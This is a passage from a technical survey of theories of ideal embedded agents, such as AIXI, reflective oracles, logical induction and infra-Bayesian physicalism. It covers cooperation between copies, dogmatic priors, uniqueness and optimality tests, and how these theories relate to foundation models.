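$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

If π and ν each have a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ but the pair has a weight of 2⁻²², the link is 18 bits. The agent's total prediction loss in that universe is then guaranteed to be at most 22 bits, compared with at most 40 bits for an agent that treats the two as independent. A universal prior provably always contains some link on average, but this does not guarantee cooperation, because a weak link can leave α below the threshold.

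### Embedded equilibria

In repeated games, such agents approach a subjective equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues call it a *subjective embedded equilibrium* because each agent treats its own actions as evidence when it works out its best policy.

Agents that always cooperate never observe what follows a defection, so the definition has to specify what they expect if they defect. It does this by assuming an agent believes that both players will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε, then taking the limit as ε goes to zero. However small ε is, the agent expects the other to defect if it defects itself, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

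An *embedded equilibrium* replaces these private beliefs with a shared distribution *q* over the universes that nature or a designer allows. If υ is the true universe, an agent considering action *a* after history *h* expects percept *e* with probability

$$p(e\mid h,a)=\begin{cases}\upsilon(e\mid h,a)&\text{if }\upsilon(h,a)>0\\[2pt] q(e\mid h,a)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agents are in equilibrium if υ is one of the allowed universes and every agent's policy is the best response to *p*.

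The result depends heavily on *q*. In a single round with the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if *q* gives the other player at most a one-half chance of cooperating when the agent defects. Mutual defection is an equilibrium if *q* gives the other player at most a one-half chance of cooperating when the agent cooperates. If *q* describes near-perfect copies, only mutual cooperation, of the two, is an equilibrium.

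But the definition also lets unrelated agents cooperate. Suppose *q* treats the players as independent and gives each a 0.2 chance of cooperating. An agent in a cooperating pair then expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from defecting, which is less than the 2 it gets from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. To evaluate an action it never takes, the agent uses *q* instead of the true universe, in which the other player cooperates, so the result doesn't depend on the agents being similar.

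Meulemans and colleagues also describe a causal rule, which updates the agent's beliefs on its percepts but not on its own actions. They prefer the evidential rule because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits current AI models that predict actions and percepts together. Cooperation is an attractive result in this game, but an agent that follows the evidential rule will do worse if it mistakes a stranger for a copy.

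A physicalist agent should cooperate with an exact copy too. The copy runs the same program on the same input, so when the agent evaluates policies for that program, it compares the outcome where both cooperate with the outcome where both defect. This reasoning does not automatically extend to a copy with one changed line, because that copy is a different program. Kosoy told Filan that she did not yet have a good solution for settings with several agents.

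### Choosing one policy for every copy

An agent could instead choose a policy at the start that governs all its copies in every situation. Updateless decision theory takes this approach. One online critic expected an updateless version of AIXI to be easy to write down, but Appel tried to construct one and ran into several obstacles.

In his version, programs that describe the world can query what the agent's policy would do after any string of observations. The search for the best policy then resembles a game with infinitely many players, one for each string, who all receive the same payoff. The best policy is a Nash equilibrium of this game, but so are some much worse ones. For example, a group of hunters might do best by catching a stag together, but if they are all catching rabbits, no single hunter gains by switching to the stag. An agent that improves its policy one situation at a time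 can similarly get stuck with a worse policy.

*Randomness causes another problem.* Suppose a world queries the agent twice in the same situation and gives a reward of 1 if the two actions match. Always choosing left or always choosing right gets 1, but tossing a fair coin each time gets only ½ on average. In ordinary game theory, mixing two equally good actions doesn't lower the expected reward. To randomize here and still get 1, the agent would have to toss the coin once and reuse the result, but a reflective oracle draws a fresh answer for every query.

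The world could store each answer and reuse it. But a program that never halts might make infinitely many queries in one step, and Appel knew of no way to keep the agent's later actions consistent with all the answers.

He then considered an oracle that draws a complete table of answers at the start. He reported that the usual fixed-point theorem could not prove that this oracle exists, because the theorem requires a compact set, and the set of probability distributions over such tables is not compact. This objection is less secure than the others because the set is compact under the standard weak topology, in which two distributions are close if they give similar probabilities to the answers on any finite list of queries. The rest of the proof may therefore be worth another attempt. Even if this oracle exists, it would not help the agent avoid the inferior equilibria.

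### What the other theories leave open

A logical inductor can assign a probability to the statement that a program cooperates on a given input, but nothing in its definition identifies that program as the agent. It can learn that two programs always give the same output before it can prove this. If both always cooperate, however, the logical induction criterion does not determine what the inductor expects one to do if the other defects. As in an embedded equilibrium, there is no evidence about actions that are never taken.

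In space-time embedded intelligence, the designer knows where the first program goes, so the agent's location is clear at the start, but the boundary between agent and world can later blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring ask "Who is the agent?" and list three things that might define its identity: its first program, its utility function, and the weights it gives to different times. They also ask where an agent ends and its environment begins, and what it means for an agent to live or die. They offer their framework as a way to state these questions formally, but do not answer them.

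The designer's view clarifies the coin toss. If the designer's utility adds up the winnings of all the copies, a program that takes the bet has an expected total of ½ × 1,024 − ½ × 100 = 462, so the designer should install it. If the designer counts the result only once, however many copies receive it, the expected total is ½ × 1 − ½ × 100 = −49.5, so the designer should install one that refuses. Both designers believe the coin is fair, but they disagree about whether an outcome matters more when more copies receive it.

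### What would settle the disagreement

The designer's calculation suggests stating what each agent values before arguing about how it should count copies. If two theories then lead to the same bets, their different probabilities for tails are only different conventions. If they lead to different bets, at least one of them fails to serve those values.

Settling the dispute over bridge rules requires measurements. Researchers could build small worlds, such as patterns in the Game of Life, that contain a simple agent with a sensor. They could then search for short programs that extract the sensor's readings and compare their lengths with the length of the world's own rules. This would show how the length of the extraction programs grows with the agent's complexity, though extending the result to our universe would take some guesswork. A proof of Kosoy's agreement conjecture would show whether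 physicalism protects an agent from simulators in the way she hopes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents should face exact copies, slightly altered copies, and strangers that imitate a copy for several rounds before defecting. A high α raises an agent's score against copies but lowers it against imitators, so the best α depends on how common each opponent is. Meulemans and colleagues' case for cooperation would be much stronger if someone proved that a natural universal prior puts α above the threshold for agents that really are copies.

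## Whether any of these ideals is the embedded limit

The argument for cooperation between copies depends on which universal prior the agents start with, and nobody has found one that is clearly the natural choice. Every candidate for the embedded limit leaves some choice of this kind open. Four tests help to decide whether that matters:

1. *Uniqueness.* The choices that the theory leaves open make no lasting difference to behaviour.
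2. *Optimality.* A theorem shows that the ideal agent does well by a standard that bad agents fail.
3. *Approach.* Reasoners with limited resources come closer to the ideal as their resources grow.
4. *Coverage.* The theory meets the demands of embeddedness without assuming any of them away.

### Who claims what

*From AGI to ASI* calls AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence, and says that the 2025 framework of Meulemans and colleagues has addressed AIXI's problem with embeddedness. It lists reflective oracles, logical induction and Gödel machines as alternatives motivated by AIXI's limitations. Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth helped write the paper, so people who built several of these theories share its assessment. Meulemans and colleagues, however, present their framework only as a step towards defining the ultimate embedded agent.

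A year after publishing infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy wrote that it was still her best guess at the type of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge to. She called this conjectured endpoint an "attractor submanifold", a surface in the space of possible minds rather than a single point. Minds could therefore share the physicalist form and still differ in their priors and goals.

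Wyeth treats AIXI as the common starting point but doubts that the question of how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act has a well-defined answer. A universe with limited computation contains only limited agents, so the answer might be a "theory of nothing". He finds infra-Bayesianism promising because it is a search for algorithms with provably good properties. But he suspects it would be hard to show that any such algorithm is a good model of a superintelligence, which might have found a better one.

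### How a prior can dictate behaviour

A universal mixture depends on the machine used to measure the length of programs. This choice hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed interpreter program, so changing machines changes the bound on total error only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that there is no such guarantee for AIXI's behaviour.

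They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from π. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture is still universal, because it gives positive weight to everything in ξ. ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so their relative weights stay fixed and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π therefore has a value of at most ε/(1 + ε).

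If ε is 0.01, the agent follows π as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 out of a possible 1, even if another policy would earn 0.9. Yet the new mixture barely affects the agent's predictions. It gives any data at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives, so its total prediction loss is at most about 8 bits greater. Leike and Hutter call a prior like this *dogmatic*.

Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter would exclude some contrived machines, but a machine that is dogmatic about a very simple policy can still meet this requirement. Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive natural weights for universal machines from how easily they imitate one another, but no stable set of weights exists.

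### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI gets the highest score on Legg's measure of intelligence only if the agent and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any version of the measure, some other machine makes AIXI score close to the minimum. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the attainable maximum on some version of the measure.

AIXI's Pareto optimality is also trivial, because every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any two policies that behave differently, there is a computable environment that leads them to their first disagreement, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Either choice can be the rewarded one, so each policy does better than the other in some environment.

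The only achievable and non-trivial standard that Leike and Hutter found is *weak asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets it if, in every environment in the class, the average gap between how well it does and the best it could still do tends to zero. AIXI fails this test. BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that adds periods of exploration, passes it, but only by trying actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. As in Kim and Lee's theorem, an agent can fall into a trap and still meet the standard. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be.

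### Whether the embedded ideals inherit the problem

The results apply to Bayesian agents generally, including reflective AIXI, as long as one can choose the prior weights freely. Reflective AIXI's mixture is an oracle program, so an environment that copies the mixture and punishes departures from π is also an oracle program and therefore belongs to the agent's hypothesis class.

Agents with beliefs about whole universes may be worse off. Meulemans and colleagues warn that such an agent can take its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Suppose its habit earns 0.5 per step, and it considers two universes:

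| | Weight | Chance that the agent departs from its habit | Reward after departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe 1 | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| Universe 2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 |

A dualistic agent with the same weights values departing at about 0.90, so it departs. The embedded agent first conditions on departing, which raises the weight of universe 2 to 98 per cent, so it values departing at about 0.02 and keeps its habit. A very weak belief in the trap is therefore enough to deter the embedded agent, though the dualistic agent would need a strong one.

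The infra-Bayesian decision rule gives the same result even without a threat. If we replace ν with a hypothesis that specifies only the results of following π, a departure from π is still worth nothing in the worst case, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. In Orseau and Ring's definition, the choice of ρ can also determine which first program is best.

The auction-based agents of Oesterheld and colleagues escape dogmatism by testing advice, and Kim and Lee's agents do so by exploring at random, but either kind of test can be fatal to the agent.

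### Several oracles and many inductors

Even if everyone agreed on a prior, reflective AIXI would depend on the choice of oracle. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then output the answer. An oracle that always answers 1 is correct, because the program then always outputs 1, and an oracle that always answers 0 is correct for the same reason. A fair coin flip also works, because the probability is then exactly ½. Each of these three behaviours belongs to some legitimate reflective oracle.

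The choice of oracle can also determine how agents coordinate. Suppose two reflective AIXIs drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep left if the other keeps left and right if the other keeps right. Under one oracle both keep left, and under another both keep right. If the agents used different oracles, they could crash. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a shared oracle gives agents a kind of "precomputed consistency", and they hope that future work can do without it. Wyeth suggests that games between copies may need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but nobody has identified a canonical one.

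Many different reasoners satisfy the logical induction criterion, and they can disagree forever. Suppose some sentences describe camera readings, each 0 or 1, and the axioms have no bearing on them. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 at every second reading turns any logical inductor into another one, because a trader who could exploit the new prices could exploit the old ones by making the same swap.

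This swap exchanges the probabilities of the sequences 0000... and 0101..., and other repeating swaps do the same for other repeating sequences. A logical inductor gives each of these infinitely many sequences a positive limiting probability, so the probabilities cannot all be equal. Some swap must therefore produce an inductor with different limiting prices.

All logical inductors eventually agree on every sentence that the axioms prove or disprove. Their remaining differences resemble those between universal priors, and they matter most when an agent has to act before the observations come in.

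### When the agent and its world both grow

One could try to define the embedded limit by giving the agent ever more computing power. Wyeth warns that the result may depend on how the agent's computing power grows compared with its environment's. A guessing game shows how this can happen.

In each game, the world draws a new secret key of *b* bits and uses it to generate a long series of lefts and rights. The agent sees the first 2*b* of these, which is nearly always enough to identify the key. It then either bets on the next one, for a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or takes a safe reward of 0.6. Suppose the fastest way to find the key is to try the possibilities one by one, and the agent has time to try 2ᵃ of them. If *b* is greater than *a*, it finds the key with probability 2ᵃ⁻ᵇ. When it doesn't find the key, a bet has an expected reward of only 0.5, so it takes the safe reward.

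| How the key grows | Key length when *a* = 20 | Key length when *a* = 40 | Games in which the agent bets | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half as fast as *a* | 10 | 20 | nearly all | 1.0 |
| always one bit ahead of *a* | 21 | 41 | half | 0.8 |
| twice as fast as *a* | 40 | 80 | almost none | 0.6 |

The agent becomes more capable without bound in every row, but its behaviour approaches a different limit in each. AIXI has unlimited computation and a fixed world, so with an ordinary prior it soon learns to bet every time, as in the first row. Agents whose rivals outgrow them approach the limit in the third row.

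The agent follows the same rule in every row, which is to search for as long as it can and bet if it finds the key. A defender of a single limit can point to this rule, but it determines the agent's behaviour only once someone specifies the agent's resources and the world's. Wyeth suggests that a complete theory would have to be something like the best program for a given physical machine, or better, for machines of every size. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, and it replaces the single limit with a family of ideals.

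### What the theories share

There is also evidence that the theories are converging. Reflective oracles and the universal inductor of Meulemans and colleagues handle self-contradicting predictions by randomizing, while logical induction relies on continuous trading. All three constructions depend on fixed-point theorems. One theory deals with programs that query one another and another with traders who bet on mathematics, so their agreement suggests that the problem may have few good solutions. However, infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a different solution, which leaves the agent's own output open and assumes the worst case.

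The guarantees about prediction overlap too. The reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, and Kusum compares this with the results for logical inductors. In general, a logical inductor's average error provably keeps returning close to zero, but the proof that it stays there requires feedback on the sentences. The reflective predictor gets this feedback automatically because it sees each bit before it predicts the next. It can also learn some of Kosoy's incomplete models.

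### Whether shared predictions mean shared behaviour

Agents can predict equally well and still act very differently. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly announces the next bit of a sequence. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior for π follows π and earns one-third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn half. Its mixture may forecast the bits almost perfectly, but the agent still follows π because it assigns a high probability to losing all future reward if it deviates.

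Even predictors that assign similar probabilities to every sequence can lead to different choices. Given any predictor that assigns every finite string a positive probability, Kusum constructs a second one whose probability for each string is within a factor of two of the first's, but which contains information that no program could extract from the first. Their predictions differ only after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, where the second predictor either doubles or halves the odds that the next bit is 1, according to an uncomputable list.

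Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the predictors' total losses never differ by more than one bit. But if the first predictor gives a probability of 1/2 that the next bit is 1, the second gives either 2/3 or 1/3, which is enough to change which bet an agent makes. Each agent faces such a choice only once, but the difference still matters if the choice is irreversible. The construction covers predictors in general, and Kusum leaves open whether two predictors in the reflective class can differ in this way.

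Good prediction does lead to good behaviour in some environments. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem of Hutter's about environments in which the latest percept reveals everything relevant and no mistake is permanent. If all of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses describe such environments and it plans ever further ahead, it eventually acts as well as possible, whatever prior weights it gave them.

An embedded agent sees only part of its world, and it can die or permanently lose its goal. The theories differ on upgrades, tampering and copies partly because those cases involve actions that the agent has never tried or can't undo.

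### Systems that predict both actions and percepts

Real systems could show what limited reasoners approach. Meulemans and colleagues compare their ideal agents with *foundation models*, large neural networks that learn from vast amounts of data to predict what comes next. Such a model predicts both what a system observes and what it does, so it covers percepts and actions together, like the mixture ρ. If it has learned from records of interacting agents, it also avoids the endless regress of agents predicting each other's predictions, because it returns a forecast directly without simulating each agent's model of the others.

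The ideal agent makes exact Bayesian updates over one unbroken history, whereas a foundation model learns by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes and then adapts to its current context. Some theoretical work suggests that gradient descent approximates a form of Bayesian inference. But training a network to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior in a changing world is still an open problem. Any practical version of the ideal agent will probably lack a grain of truth, and nobody knows whether its advantages would then fade gradually or disappear.

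The convergence theorems also don't cover the written step-by-step reasoning that many current systems use. According to Meulemans and colleagues, such reasoning adds computation but no new observations, so it helps an imperfect predictor but would be useless to an ideal one. Real systems benefit from it because they have a limitation that the ideal leaves out.

*From AGI to ASI* argues that training ever larger predictors can count as a limited form of universal compression that improves with scale. Following AIXI's recipe would then mean adding explicit planning, though the report leaves open how closely present systems follow it. It also suggests that gathering data from many interesting sources may reduce the effect of an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Such data could weaken a dogmatic prior if they show what happened to others who departed from π. More data from the agent's own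 past of following π would not help, because ν and ξ predict that past equally well.

The resemblance is therefore reasonable evidence that capable systems will model themselves and their surroundings together. It is much weaker evidence about how they will act, since agents with the same joint model can still differ in how far ahead they plan.

### The four tests applied

| Theory | Unique? | Optimality theorem | Do limited reasoners approach it? | What it leaves out |
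|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no: depends on the universal machine | best only under its own prior | yes, for a nearly optimal version, at enormous cost | all the demands of embeddedness |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | no: depends on ρ | best by definition | no known method | none for the agent, but the designer chooses from outside |
| Reflective AIXI | no: depends on the prior and the oracle | best under its own beliefs; nearly best responses in games if it uses Thompson sampling | yes, in the limit | limited size, tampering, self-location |
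| Self-predicting variants | no: depend on the prior, the oracle and the planning horizon | nearly optimal only with extra conditions, longer planning or exploration | yes, in the limit, for versions with a reflective oracle | limited size, edited memory |
| Logical induction | no: many inductors | no efficient trader can exploit it | yes, but with no computable bound on the time needed | choice of actions, self-location |
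| Boundedly rational inductive agents | no: many patterns of play | rejects advice only after enough failed tests | yes, with little extra computation per round | long-term plans, fatal mistakes |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | no: depends on the weights, and there may be no best agent | none yet about learning | unknown | a full account of other agents; it also takes memory on trust |

None of the theories passes all four tests, and uniqueness is the one they all fail.

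The results for optimality and coverage suggest a trade-off. AIXI has precise theorems, but they are about an agent that is not embedded in its environment. Space-time embedded intelligence covers almost every aspect of embeddedness, but very little has been proved about it. The auction-based agents have the best results on approach, but in their theory the value of an option is only its immediate reward. A theory can therefore do well on one test because it omits the problem that another test measures.

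Kosoy's conjecture could still be true, since it requires minds to converge only on a type, but it needs a mechanism for that convergence. Self-modification alone may not be enough, because an agent that judges every change by its present goal will keep that goal. For example, an agent that cares only about its percepts could come to believe the physicalist account of the world without changing what it cares about. Competition might do more, if physicalist agents tended to outlast the others. Which agents last would depend on the worlds they compete in, and on whether those worlds grow faster than the agents do.
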